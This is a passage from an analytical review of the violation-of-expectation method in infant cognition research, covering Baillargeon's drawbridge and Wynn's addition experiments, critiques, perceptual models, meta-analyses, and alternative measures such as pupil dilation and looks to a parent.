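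At 4½ months, babies looked 11.5 seconds longer at the impossible event when there was a box, and the difference disappeared without it. Nine of the 12 babies in the box group looked at the impossible event for at least 9 seconds longer. This time Baillargeon compared the groups directly and found that the effect of the swing depended reliably on whether there was a box.

The evidence from the younger babies is weaker. As a group, they showed no reliable preference. Baillargeon noticed only after examining the data that babies who had habituated within six or seven trials looked longer at the impossible event, while slower ones did not. A split chosen after seeing the results can easily be a fluke, so she ran another experiment with a Mr. Potato Head toy behind the screen and found the same pattern. This experiment had no group without the toy, but fast habituators in the earlier no-box group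 had shown no preference for the larger swing.

The claim about 3½-month-olds therefore rests on 21 of the 44 babies who saw a hidden object. The others may have been tired or inattentive, since they were fussier during the test, or they may not yet have formed the expectation. Baillargeon left this open, along with whether the expectation is innate or learned. A failure in this task is hard to interpret in any case, because to succeed the baby must both register that the box still exists and expect the screen not to pass through it.

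### What defenders mean by expectation and surprise

Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, explain the reasoning behind the method as it has since developed. In their account, a baby forms a representation of the event and applies its working model of the world to it, which produces an expectation about the outcome. If the outcome doesn't match, the baby keeps looking to try to explain what happened.

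An expectation in this sense can be wrong. By about 6½ months, infants expect a box to stay up if at least half of its base rests on a support. At 7½ months, they respond as though something were wrong when a box balances on only the middle third of its base, although a box can balance this way. Findings like this led researchers to replace the terms "possible" and "impossible" with "expected" and "unexpected", and also show that infants' looking doesn't simply follow what adults find odd.

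Margoni and colleagues allow that a baby may sometimes work out what should have happened only after seeing the outcome, rather than predicting it in advance. The baby would look longer in either case, so total looking time doesn't show which one occurred.

In these experiments, "surprise" means only that the baby has detected a violation. Babies rarely make a surprised face; they are more likely to go still or look serious. Saying that a baby looked longer because it was surprised therefore adds no evidence, since it only restates the disputed claim that the baby looked longer because it detected a violation.

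Kidd and colleagues found that babies look away sooner from highly improbable events, which seems to count against this account. Margoni and colleagues reply that those babies were watching long runs of objects appearing and disappearing, with up to 30 reveals in a trial, and were probably looking for patterns rather than applying what they knew about objects. That is plausible, but it means that babies don't always look longer at unexpected events, so researchers have to show that they do in the kind of task being used.

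Some evidence suggests that babies look for explanations. In one experiment, 5½-month-olds watched a tall toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half, without appearing in the window. They looked longer at this than at the same event with a rabbit too short to reach the window. Other babies first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and then looked equally long at both events. They may have worked out that one rabbit had stopped before the window and another had come out at the far side. Both groups saw the same test events, so the look of the window is unlikely to explain the difference.

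If infants look longer because an event violates their expectations, habituation isn't essential either. Margoni and colleagues describe an experiment without any preliminary trials, in which 4½-month-olds saw a hand release a box on a platform or in mid-air. The box stayed put in both cases, and the babies looked longer when it was in mid-air. When the hand kept hold of the box, they looked equally long at both. Because there were no habituation trials, a preference built up during habituation can't explain the result.

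### What controls have to rule out

Margoni and colleagues accept that longer looking at the unexpected event is never enough by itself to show what infants expected. They illustrate the necessary controls with experiments on fairness. In one, 9-month-olds watched a person divide two items between two animated puppets. The infants looked longer when one puppet got both items than when each got one. They may have expected a fair division, but there are simpler explanations, and each requires a different control.

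A no-expectation control tests whether babies look longer at a lopsided arrangement just because it is more eye-catching. The researchers kept the arrangement the same but used puppets that didn't move or talk, so there was nobody to treat unfairly. The babies looked equally long at both outcomes.

Babies might instead expect similar characters to have similar numbers of things, whoever put them there. This expectation is simpler than one of fairness, and testing for it requires what Margoni and colleagues call a shallow-expectation control. In this control, the person lifted covers to reveal items that the puppets already had. The babies again looked equally long at both outcomes.

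A conceptual-variation control changes the situation so that children should expect something different. In an experiment with 19-month-olds, a monkey puppet had two items to share between another monkey and a giraffe. The children looked longer if the giraffe got anything, as though they expected a monkey to favor its own group when there was not enough for everyone. When the monkey had three items and kept one, they looked longer at any unequal division. A preference for one kind of arrangement would not explain both results.

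The first two controls depend on babies looking equally long, which can happen for reasons unrelated to what they expect. For example, puppets that don't move might not hold a baby's attention, whatever the puppets receive. These controls are more convincing when the difference between the experimental and control groups is itself reliable, as it was here. A control that reverses or redirects the preference is more persuasive, because boredom would not produce that result.

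A null result is as ambiguous here as in other looking-time experiments. Margoni and colleagues mention possible causes such as events that go by too fast and babies who have sat through too many trials. They also discuss a few experiments in which babies looked longer at the expected event, and tentatively suggest that the babies were wary of a badly behaved character, distressed by the unexpected event, or trying to work out two things at once. Each explanation may be right, but if a theory allows babies with an expectation to look longer at either event, or at neither, it is difficult to refute with looking times unless its defenders predict the result beforehand.

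The method also can't show how strongly a baby holds an expectation. Margoni and colleagues treat it as a yes-or-no test, so a looking-time difference of 20 seconds in one task and 10 in another would not mean the first violation was twice as surprising.

### The assumptions, and Paulus's case for giving up the method

To conclude from the drawbridge experiment that babies know that hidden objects persist, one has to assume that:

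- the babies noticed that the box stood in the screen's path, and remembered it for the three seconds or so between its disappearance and the collision;
- they saw a solid screen and a solid box in one continuous event, as an adult would;
- nothing else about the impossible event made them look longer at it;
- babies look longer at events that break their expectations;
- the expectation was about a hidden, solid object, rather than something narrower, such as that this screen stops when there has been a box behind it.

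The control groups mainly test the assumption that nothing else was responsible. Evidence for the others has to come largely from elsewhere.

The developmental psychologist Markus Paulus thinks that this is too much to assume. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, compares four ways of using looking time, in order of how much researchers must take for granted:

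| Method | What researchers conclude | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential looking | Infants can tell two displays apart and favour one | Longer looking reflects more attention |
| Habituation, then a changed display | Infants noticed the change | They also remember the old display and have seen enough of it |
| Familiarization, then old and new side by side | Infants can tell old from new | Researchers can also make sense of a preference for either one |
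| Violation of expectation | Infants have some knowledge about the world | They also understand the event as intended, look longer out of surprise, and are surprised because of that knowledge |

Paulus considers the last method the most speculative and argues that researchers should stop using it. He thinks looking is weak evidence of surprise, since people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust, and can be surprised without staring. He also thinks surprise is weak evidence of knowledge, since it doesn't show what a person knows.

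His point about staring is weaker against a controlled comparison than against a single look. Fear could explain the drawbridge result only if babies found the 180-degree swing more frightening with a box in its path, and that would be hard to explain without mentioning the collision. Inferring knowledge from surprise is a more serious problem, because many different expectations could lead a baby to look longer at the same event. Paulus adds that complicated displays have too many features for researchers to control for them all.

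Paulus also doubts that anyone can check the method against real life. Psychologists can compare a test of helpfulness with how helpful people are in real life. But infants don't form groups with stable hierarchies, so it is unclear what real-life behavior could be used to check the claim that they understand social dominance. When they have to search or answer aloud, some older children fail tests of abilities that researchers have attributed to infants. Defenders of the method can reply that those tests are more demanding, as Piaget's critics said of his. Paulus asks how anyone could show that an ability is missing if this reply is always available. He recommends more specific measures, such as eye-tracking, but accepts that these need assumptions too.

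### Stahl and Kibbe's reply

In *Great expectations*, Stahl and Kibbe defend the method's construct validity, meaning that it measures what researchers say it measures. They point out that babies also respond to these events in other ways, such as exploring objects that behaved strangely. They also argue that critics usually find a separate perceptual explanation for each experiment and overlook the pattern across many of them. For example, babies have responded to apparent violations of solidity involving different objects and movements. A single explanation, that babies expect objects to be solid, covers all of these cases.

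They give an example of how a control can separate the look of a display from its meaning. Six-month-olds looked longer when a hidden doll's face had turned into a ball, or a ball into a face. When the experimenters used the face upside down, the babies did not look longer at the change. An upside-down face differs from a ball about as much as an upright one does, so the size of the visual difference doesn't explain the result. (It might still matter that upright faces are easier for babies to recognise and remember.)

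Stahl and Kibbe note that many theories of learning give a central role to prediction errors, which are mismatches between what a learner expects and what happens. A baby who didn't notice violated expectations would have trouble learning anything. So babies probably detect some violations, but this doesn't show that a violation caused any particular long look.

The reply supports the link between looking and surprise better than the link between surprise and knowledge. If babies also explore an object after it seems to pass through a wall, they probably weren't just staring blankly. But they might also explore the object if they had only a narrow expectation about rolling cars and walls. Stahl and Kibbe concede that perceptual explanations may be right for some results and that some findings, including some on false beliefs, have not replicated consistently. They think researchers should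 therefore judge experiments together and use several measures rather than give up the method.

### How much a long look should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should raise confidence in an explanation. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Let E be the hypothesis that babies have the expectation, and L the result that they look longer at the unexpected event. Then:

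P(E | L) = P(L | E) × P(E) / [P(L | E) × P(E) + P(L | not E) × P(not E)]

P(E) is the confidence in the hypothesis before the experiment, and P(E | L) is the confidence after it. P(L | E) is the chance of the result if babies have the expectation, and P(L | not E) is the chance if they don't.

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that babies have the expectation. Babies who have it would look longer in 80% of experiments, since some experiments would fail because the babies were tired or the display was badly paced. Without controls, babies who lack it might still look longer in 50% of experiments, perhaps because they like the larger movement. A longer look would then raise the person's confidence only slightly, to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25), or about 62%.

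Now suppose the experiment has good controls, so the result includes both longer looking with the box in the way and no such preference without it. If babies who lack the expectation would produce that pattern only 10% of the time, and we leave the 80% unchanged for simplicity, the calculation becomes 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%.

The improvement comes entirely from making the result unlikely under other explanations. Without controls, even a perfectly sensitive experiment, in which babies with the expectation always looked longer, would raise confidence only to 67%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on the controls, and a report that babies "looked longer at the impossible event" omits them.

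The 10% is also the figure people dispute. A control lowers it only for the explanations it tests, and Paulus thinks too many others remain. Stahl and Kibbe rely on the accumulated experiments. Five uncontrolled experiments like the one above would raise confidence from 50% to about 91%, but only if the chance of a misleading result were independent in each. If one overlooked preference produced all five results, the other four would add almost nothing to the first. Varying the objects and movements therefore helps only if the different versions would need different simpler explanations.

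How confident someone is after the experiment also depends on how confident they were before it. Someone who thought it only 10% likely that a 5-month-old has the expectation would be about 47% confident after the well-controlled experiment, while someone who began at 50% would be at 89%, even if the two agreed about every detail of the experiment.

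## Explanations of longer looking that need no knowledge

People who disagree about what infants know also disagree about which rival explanations an experiment has to rule out. The developmental psychologists Marshall Haith and Elizabeth Spelke debated this at a meeting of the Society for Research in Child Development in Washington in April 1997. Haith thought psychologists were reading far too much into babies' looking, while Spelke thought critics like him were asking for proof that no science could supply.

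### Haith and Spelke on the burden of proof

Haith (1998), in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, asked how much of the thinking that psychologists attribute to infants happens in the infant rather than in the psychologist. He said that researchers "must fend off every possible perceptual interpretation" of a difference in looking times before turning to a cognitive one (quoted in Spelke, 1998, *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*).

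In Karen Wynn's experiment on addition, a baby watches a screen hide one doll and then a hand place a second doll behind the screen. Wynn took the results as evidence that babies keep track of the hidden dolls. Haith suggested that a sensory trace of the first doll, like the streak a sparkler leaves in the dark, might last until the screen came down. Spelke replied that in a lit room adults' traces last at most a tenth as long as this would require, and that nobody had found longer ones in infants. The explanation also fails for experiments in which objects stayed out of sight for much longer, moved while they were out of sight, or had surfaces the baby never saw.

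Her wider objection was that any finding has infinitely many possible explanations, so a researcher could never finish eliminating the perceptual ones. She wanted researchers who explain looking by a sensory process to provide evidence for that process, just as those who explain it by knowledge must provide evidence for the knowledge. She also thought that both explanations should account for all the relevant findings, and that no one should assume either is true just because no one has disproved it.

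Some psychologists cite parsimony, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, as a reason to assume that infants lack knowledge. Spelke answered that the principle applies to a whole theory of development. Every such theory has to account for what adults know about objects. A theory that credits a 5-month-old with very little knowledge starts simply but needs a longer explanation of how the child acquires the rest.

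She is right that the mere possibility of another explanation is weak evidence against a claim. In terms of Bayes' rule, an explanation that almost nobody believes barely changes the chance of getting the result from babies who lack the expectation. But many lean explanations rely only on preferences that both sides already accept, such as babies sometimes looking longer at things because they are new or moving, so they require no new assumptions. It seems reasonable to ask researchers to rule out preferences for which there is independent evidence, but not every process that a critic can imagine.

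### Movement and familiarity in the drawbridge experiment

Allen and Bickhard (2013), in *Stepping off the pendulum*, review the criticisms of Baillargeon's drawbridge experiment and largely agree with them. In one of these criticisms, Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) suspected that babies simply like larger movements. Baillargeon's control group, which saw the shorter swing and the 180-degree swing without a box, had looked about equally long at both. Rivera and colleagues thought that two preferences had cancelled out in this group, because the shorter swing was new after habituation but the 180-degree swing had more movement. They left out the habituation trials so that neither swing was more familiar. Babies then looked longer at the 180-degree swing even without a box, and for about as long as other babies did when a box stood in the way.

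Babies probably like the larger movement, but that can't fully explain Baillargeon's result. Both her groups went through habituation, so the two preferences should have cancelled out in both. Instead, only the 4½-month-olds who saw a box looked longer at the larger movement, and a perceptual account has to explain why the box made a difference.

Bogartz and colleagues attributed the longer looking to familiarity and novelty. They tried to separate familiarity from impossibility, which went together in Baillargeon's design. They habituated one group of 5½-month-olds to the screen swinging alone, one to the possible event, and one to the impossible event, then showed each group the other two events. If impossibility matters, babies habituated to the possible event should look much longer at the impossible one, and switching from the impossible event to the possible one should have less effect.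 They found no sign of this. Looking depended on how many habituation trials the babies had seen, on changes in the swing, and on whether the box was there.

Other experiments also found that exposure affects which event infants look at longer. Schilling gave 4- and 6-month-olds either 7 or 12 trials before the test, and their preferences depended on both age and the number of trials. Cashon and Cohen gave 8-month-olds up to 20 trials. Infants who habituated looked longer at the possible event, which had the new movement. Those who hadn't habituated after 20 trials looked longer at the impossible event, as Baillargeon's infants had.

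Baillargeon's data don't fit well with a preference for the familiar. Among her 3½-month-olds, it was the fast habituators who looked longer at the impossible event, although the slow ones should have found its familiar swing more attractive. Cashon and Cohen's infants were more than twice as old, which may explain why the results differ. But a preference for the familiar should also have appeared in Baillargeon's group that saw no box. Perhaps the box made the scene harder to take in, so babies stayed interested in the familiar movement for longer. But without an independent measure of difficulty, this explanation is hard to test for the same reason as Hunter and Ames's account, which is that it's too flexible.

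Baillargeon has replied to critics that their procedures differed from hers in details such as the lighting, the distance to the screen and the pause between trials. Allen and Bickhard see little reason why a baby who understands the event should be so sensitive to these details. Baillargeon's reply would be stronger if the critics' infants had shown no preferences at all. Spelke had raised that problem with an earlier study of partly hidden objects by Bogartz and Shinskey. The infants in that study did not respond to novelty even when the first object had been in full view, so the method may have been too weak to detect anything. But in the drawbridge studies, babies did respond to changes in the display.

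### A model that never represents the hidden box

Schöner and Thelen (2006), in *Using Dynamic Field Theory to Rethink Infant Habituation*, proposed a model in which the box matters, but not because it is in the way. A field, in this kind of model, is a population of simulated nerve cells, arranged so that similar displays excite neighbouring cells. The model has two fields and works roughly like this:

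1. A display excites cells in the activation field. The simulated baby looks at the display while their activity is high.
2. That activity feeds the inhibition field, which builds up and pushes the activity down until the baby looks away.
3. Some inhibition remains when the display comes back, so the next look is shorter. This is habituation.
4. A new display excites cells with less inhibition, so the baby looks longer again. If it resembles the old display, it inherits some of the inhibition.

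Allen and Bickhard say that to explain the drawbridge result, the model needs to assume that the 180-degree swing provides more input than the shorter one, as Rivera and colleagues' results suggest, and that the box boosts activation. The numbers below are invented and far simpler than the model, but they show how such assumptions could produce Baillargeon's result. Habituation to the 180-degree swing has left a lot of inhibition for that swing and less for the shorter one.

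| Event | Input | Inhibition | Activation without the box | Activation if the box doubles the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180° swing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Shorter swing | 7 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

Without the box, the simulated baby looks equally long at both events. With the box, it looks longer at the 180-degree swing. The box's boost must act more strongly on the larger input, because adding the same amount to both events would leave the totals equal. In the model, looking depends on a non-linear interaction between the two fields. The model does not represent that the box is behind the screen or that the screen should hit it.

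Allen and Bickhard say that the model accounts for virtually all the drawbridge findings from both sides of the debate. They say it also produces familiarity preferences after short exposure and effects of test order. If so, these looking times can arise without a representation of a hidden object. That weakens the drawbridge result as evidence for object permanence, although it doesn't show that real babies work this way.

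The 1985 control group's result, no overall preference when the box stood to one side, is hard to explain with the model. That result was not clear-cut, but if the box boosts activation, there must be a reason it did so only when it stood in the screen's path.

The model also covers only one of many experiments. Baillargeon has challenged her critics to find a single perceptual explanation that accounts for a list of 30 experiments better than hers does. Allen and Bickhard reply that an experiment can be confounded whether or not anyone has a theory that unifies the results, and that she assumes all 30 concern the same ability. They are right about the drawbridge experiment on its own, but the others are still evidence about whether infants represent hidden objects. In the tall-rabbit experiment, for example, babies responded differently to the same test events if they had seen a second rabbit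 beforehand. It isn't obvious how a boost in activation would explain that without some record of where the second rabbit had gone.

Schöner and Thelen warned that small changes in displays or timing can reverse a preference, so an experimenter who keeps adjusting a procedure could end up with nearly any result. A modeller who can choose how strongly the box boosts activation could do the same. A harder test would be to fix the strengths in advance and then predict the result of a new experiment. Perone and Spencer (2013) add that this model and similar ones treat looking as an output of cognitive processing and leave out its role in exploration.

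Schlesinger and Casey, in *Visual Expectations in Infants*, tested a perceptual model on new infants, using another of Baillargeon's experiments. A toy car rolls down a ramp, passes behind a screen and comes out the other side. In the possible event, the baby first sees a box behind the track. In the impossible event, the box is on the track, but the car comes out anyway. Their model was a small neural network with a sharp centre of vision and a blurred surround. It learned by trial and error to keep the car in view, and had no memory or ability to predict.

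The model's gaze fell mostly on the centre of the display, and more on the right than the left. It fell more on the centre during the impossible event and more on the left during the possible one. When 20 six-month-olds watched the real events, their gaze matched the general distribution the model had predicted, but not the predicted differences between the two events. The infants also looked longer overall at the impossible event, as Baillargeon had found, although this difference depended heavily on which event they saw first. They had shown no reliable preference for either position of the box before the car appeared, so the box's position alone is unlikely to explain the longer looking. This counts against a model that reacts only to the current display. Schöner and Thelen's model carries inhibition over from earlier trials, so it might do better.

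### Wynn's addition and subtraction experiment

In Wynn's experiment, published in *Nature* in 1992, some 5-month-olds saw an addition. A screen hid a doll on a small stage, a hand put a second doll behind the screen, and the screen came away to reveal either two dolls or one. Other babies saw a subtraction, in which there were two dolls at first and a hand took one away. Each baby saw the correct and incorrect outcomes alternately, three times each. Babies looked longer at the incorrect outcome, which was one doll after the addition and two after the subtraction. In a further experiment, they looked longer at three dolls than at two after 1 + 1, which suggests that they expected exactly two, not just more than one.

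Wynn concluded, on thin statistical evidence, that infants can represent small numbers and calculate with them. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019), a critical blog post, points out that the p-values in the first two studies were .046 and .047, just under the usual limit of .05. The .047 came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given about .09.

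Psychologists who accept that babies keep track of the dolls still disagree about how babies do it. *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants* (Carey, 2002) describes an alternative called the object-file model, in which the baby keeps a mental record of each doll and matches the records one by one with the dolls that appear. If a doll is missing, one record is left over. This matching requires memory for hidden objects but no idea of "two".

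Results from older infants fit the object-file model well. At 10 and 12 months, babies who watch an experimenter put crackers into two containers choose two over one and three over two, but do not reliably choose four over one. If they were relying on a rough sense of quantity, four against one should be the easiest choice. Wang and Kibbe (2024) pooled 22 experiments with 367 infants aged 10 to 20 months. They found strong evidence that infants fail catastrophically beyond a small number of objects, and moderate evidence that they succeed with fewer than four. On this reading, Wynn's infants remembered the hidden dolls but were not doing arithmetic.

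### Cohen and Marks's alternative

Cohen and Marks argued in 2002 that babies could produce Wynn's results without keeping track of hidden dolls. They proposed that babies look longer at displays with more objects, and also at displays with the familiar number of objects, which is the number on the stage at the start of the event.

| Event and outcomes | Wynn's babies looked longer at | Calculation predicts | Familiarity predicts | More objects predicts |
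|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 − 1 = 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + 1 = 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 | No preference | 3 |

Neither preference alone fits every row. Together they do, provided that familiarity wins when they conflict.

Wynn describes their experiments in a reply printed alongside Carey's. In one, 5-month-olds saw additions or subtractions with four different outcomes, from no objects to three. They looked longest at the number they had seen at the start. In another, babies saw displays of different sizes and tended to look longer at the larger ones. The last experiment involved no adding or subtracting. A screen hid one or two objects and then revealed anything from none to three. Babies looked longer when the number was unchanged, even though no other outcome was possible.

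That is a problem for a rich reading, because a baby who expects hidden objects to persist should look longer when the number changes. Wynn suggested that the babies might have ignored the impossibility because four outcomes overloaded them, or because seeing three impossible outcomes for every possible one taught them that anything can happen. But even if either explanation is right, familiarity could still drive how long babies look in a task much like hers. She also noted that Cohen and Marks had not shown that their method could detect any violation.

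Her objection to the idea that babies simply prefer more objects is stronger. The babies in her experiment looked longer at three dolls than at two from the start of the test. The babies in Cohen and Marks's experiment looked longer at two objects than at three in the first half of the session, and preferred larger displays only in the second half. So Cohen and Marks's data don't support their explanation of her 1 + 1 = 3 result.

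Carey proposed testing Cohen and Marks's explanation directly by repeating Wynn's experiment, otherwise unchanged, without the addition or subtraction for half the babies. If they are right, both groups should prefer the same outcomes. She expected they wouldn't, partly because of an experiment by Spelke and colleagues. In that experiment, 4-month-olds watched an object go back and forth behind two separate screens. For some babies, the object crossed the gap between the screens. For others, nothing appeared in the gap, which is possible only with two objects. All the babies had seen only one object at a time, so a preference for the familiar would make both groups look longer when the screens came away to reveal one object. Only the babies who had seen nothing cross the gap looked longer at that outcome.

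By 7 or 8 months, babies succeed in Wynn's task with solid objects but fail with piles of sand that look identical to the objects when at rest. Familiarity is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. The result also counts against another lean explanation, that babies track the amount of visible material. There is some evidence that amount matters to them, since Clearfield and Mix got babies used to sets of two or three squares and found that they looked longer when the total length of the outlines changed, but not when the number did. But if tracking amount were enough for Wynn's task, babies should succeed with sand too.

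Carey questioned whether familiarity is the simpler explanation, since babies who recognise a display as familiar must also have stored a record of what they saw earlier and compared the display with that record. But keeping such a record requires less than updating it while the objects are out of sight, and the dispute is about whether infants do that updating.

### Replications of Wynn's result

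Carey listed replications from several independent laboratories and one failure, by Wakeley, Rivera and Langer in 2000, which did not make her doubt the effect. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, later combined 12 studies that repeated or extended the experiment. Infants looked longer at the incorrect outcome, with a standardized mean difference of 0.34. Five tests for publication bias gave mixed results. Christodoulou and colleagues thought moderate bias was probable but expected the effect to remain positive after allowing for it. Replication Index expresses less confidence, arguing that publication bias inflates the effect sizes that go into a meta-analysis.

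The meta-analysis supports Wynn's observation more than her explanation, because Cohen and Marks's explanation also predicts longer looking at the incorrect outcome. Christodoulou and colleagues examined ten study characteristics, found that none reliably predicted the size of the effect, and concluded that the mechanism was still unclear.

### Two kinds of novelty in 76 studies

Each explanation so far applies to one experiment, but the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed a more general one. According to Cognition and Culture's *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?*, she attributes many findings about false beliefs to low-level novelty. In her account, babies look longer the more the colours, shapes and movements of a test event differ from those they remember.

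If visual novelty explained violation-of-expectation results in general, the same factors should strengthen or weaken babies' responses to visual novelty and to violated expectations. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, using 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They screened 2,798 records and kept 33 papers, five of them unpublished, on what infants expect of solid objects and of agents pursuing goals. These papers do not include the drawbridge experiment or Wynn's.

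In one typical study, babies first see a ball roll along a platform. They then see it roll along a new platform that supports it, which is new but expected, or past the end of a platform so that it hovers in mid-air. Kunin and colleagues defined two effects:

Violation effect = looking at the first unexpected event − looking at the first expected event

Perceptual novelty effect = looking at the first expected event − looking at the last habituation or familiarization event

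They accepted a study only if the expected event was at least as visually new as the unexpected one. Visual novelty by itself should therefore not favour the unexpected event. The results were:

| | Violation | Perceptual novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in looking | 2.13 s | 1.70 s |
| Standardized mean difference (95% confidence interval) | 0.290 (0.208 to 0.372) | 0.239 (0.109 to 0.369) |
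| Ratio of looking times | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Studies with an effect above zero | 62 of 76 | 49 of 76 |
| Habituation instead of familiarization | No reliable difference | Larger effect |
| Older infants | Smaller effect | No reliable difference |

The novelty and violation effects were both small, at less than a third of a standard deviation. A baby who looks at the expected event for 10 seconds would look at the unexpected one for about 12.5. The two effects did not differ reliably in size, and the data were about five times more likely if the effects were equal than if they were not. Since the novelty effect was positive on average, a general preference for the familiar can't explain the violation effect in this sample. However, the sample excludes several papers that reported familiarity preferences, because they lacked the figures needed to calculate both effects.

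The evidence on publication bias was mixed. Without publication bias, small, imprecise studies should overestimate the true effect about as often as they underestimate it. For violations, they erred towards large positive effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak or negative results were never published. Results for perceptual novelty, which researchers had no particular reason to report selectively, showed no such imbalance. A different method, checking whether significant results are over-represented, found no evidence of bias for either effect.

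Kunin and colleagues then estimated what the violation effect would be without publication bias. Filling in the apparently missing studies reduced it from 0.290 to 0.166, and the method based on significance gave 0.228. Both estimates are reliably above zero, so publication bias probably doesn't account for the whole effect, though it may account for more than two-fifths.

### Whether the second cause is knowledge

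Kunin and colleagues concluded that perceptual and "conceptual" novelty influence looking independently, mainly because the novelty effect and the violation effect had different predictors. Studies that habituated infants found a larger novelty effect than studies with a fixed number of familiarization trials, but not a larger violation effect. The violation effect was smaller in older infants, while the novelty effect did not reliably change with age.

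They consider data from individual infants their strongest evidence. In 22 habituation studies with 499 infants, those who habituated in fewer trials showed a larger novelty effect. In 21 familiarization studies with 603 infants, those whose looking had fallen by half also showed a larger novelty effect. Neither measure predicted the violation effect.

Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because the last habituation look is in the formula for the novelty effect but not in the one for the violation effect. Habituation continues until looks become short, so the last look is short and the novelty effect is larger almost automatically. A last look that is short by chance also makes the novelty effect larger. This weakens the link between habituation and the novelty effect as evidence for two separate processes.

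Looking time for the expected event raises a related problem, because it appears in both formulas with opposite signs. Suppose a baby looks at the last habituation event for 8 seconds, the expected event for 10 and the unexpected one for 12. Both effects are 2 seconds. If a distraction cuts the look at the expected event to 9 seconds, the novelty effect drops to 1 second and the violation effect rises to 3. Kunin and colleagues therefore estimated both effects in one model and found that habituation and age still acted on them differently. This is a more direct test, but it doesn't remove the built-in link between habituation and the look at the last habituation event.

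The age difference doesn't have that problem, but it is hard to interpret because, as Kunin and colleagues point out, researchers may design simpler experiments for younger infants. The difference would also be surprising if the violation effect simply measured how much infants know, since older infants presumably know more.

Even if two processes are at work, it doesn't follow that one of them uses concepts. If babies liked large movements but gradually grew out of it, and unexpected events tended to contain more movement, babies would look longer at those events. The difference would shrink with age and wouldn't depend on habituation. Kunin and colleagues found this pattern, which a preference for movement could produce without any expectation about objects or agents.

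Movement is unlikely to explain all 76 studies. An agent that jumps higher than it needs to moves further than one that takes the efficient path, but in the example with the ball, the path is the same in both events. The violation effect did not differ reliably between studies of objects and studies of agents. It also did not depend on whether the expected event was visually newer than the unexpected one or only equally new. This is more direct evidence against visual novelty than the different predictors are. Explaining all the studies without knowledge would require some other feature that unexpected events share, or several features that each happen to make infants look longer at the unexpected event.

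Control conditions could help to find such features, but Kunin and colleagues left them out of their main results and analysed them separately (31 studies with 595 infants). To support a conceptual reading, the violation effect should be reliably larger in the experiments than in controls with the same movements and objects. Brain imaging might also help. When adults watched events of this kind, areas involved in goal-directed attention and in processing particular kinds of content responded to the violations, but early visual areas did not. Infants' brains may not respond in the same way, and Kunin and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments with infants. Other researchers have looked for additional signs in behaviour. For example, *Investigating looking and social looking measures* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) compared social looking with looking time in 6-month-olds.

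## Whether other measures agree with looking time

Babies respond to events in other ways besides looking: their pupils widen, they turn to a parent, and older ones grab objects and bang them on the table. If babies look longer at an event because it broke an expectation, some of these other responses should also differ between that event and an ordinary one. But a second measure helps only if it doesn't share the weakness of the first. If babies' pupils also widen at anything new, wide pupils at an impossible event don't show whether the babies reacted to its being impossible or just to its being new.

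### Pupils, and crossing novelty with possibility

Jackson and Sirois (2009), in *Infant cognition*, dealt with this mainly through the design of their experiment. Like Bogartz and colleagues before them, they wanted to separate an event's familiarity from its impossibility. A factorial design does this by including every combination of the two. These invented looking times, in seconds, show why that matters:

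| | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8 | 8 |
| New | 11 | 11 |

Someone who compared only the familiar possible event with the new impossible one would find 3 extra seconds of looking and might take that as a sign of knowledge. But the whole table shows that novelty accounts for all 3 seconds. If impossibility mattered too, the numbers in the right-hand column would be higher.

Jackson and Sirois also measured pupil dilation. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, and an eye-tracker can follow the change from moment to moment, whereas looking time gives one number per trial. Jackson and Sirois reported that the pupil data helped them interpret otherwise ambiguous looking times, though they presented the study as an illustration of the method. Pupils also widen when a picture gets darker or a baby is alarmed, so interpreting pupil dilation requires a linking hypothesis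 as much as interpreting looking time does. Their factorial design is more widely useful because it works with any measure.

### Looks to a parent

Dunn and Bremner tested whether looks to a parent could distinguish a broken expectation from plain novelty. They habituated 20 six-month-olds to either a toy hedgehog or a toy snail. On each trial, a hand put the toy behind a screen and came out empty, and then the screen dropped to reveal the toy. In the test, half the babies saw the hand bring in the other toy and the screen drop to reveal it, which was new but ordinary. The rest saw the hand bring in the familiar toy, but the screen dropped to reveal the other one.

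Looking time rose in both groups, with no reliable difference between them. Looks to the parent, who sat slightly behind the baby and to one side, rose reliably only after the switch, from an average of 0.38 on the last habituation trial to 1.88 on the first test trial. The average after the ordinary change was 1.1. The groups did not differ on later trials. Dunn and Bremner concluded that social looking is an unambiguous measure of violated expectations.

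That is a lot to conclude from ten babies in each group. The switch group's two averages also can't be simple averages of whole numbers over ten babies, which would have only one decimal place. They may be transformed scores, or leave out some infants. The two tests weren't quite equally novel either, though Dunn and Bremner say they were. Babies who saw the ordinary change had already seen the new toy in the hand, while for babies in the switch group it appeared suddenly when the screen dropped. A sudden new toy might make a baby turn to a parent even if the baby had forgotten which toy went behind the screen. A useful control would be for the hand to bring in the new toy under a cloth, so that it appeared just as suddenly without contradicting what the baby had just seen.

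Walden and colleagues found that 6- and 9-month-olds looked at their caregiver more after incorrect outcomes in Wynn's addition and subtraction task. Dunn and Bremner point out that those outcomes were also familiar, the same problem Cohen and Marks raised about looking time. Looks to the caregiver and looking time could therefore agree because familiarity affects both.

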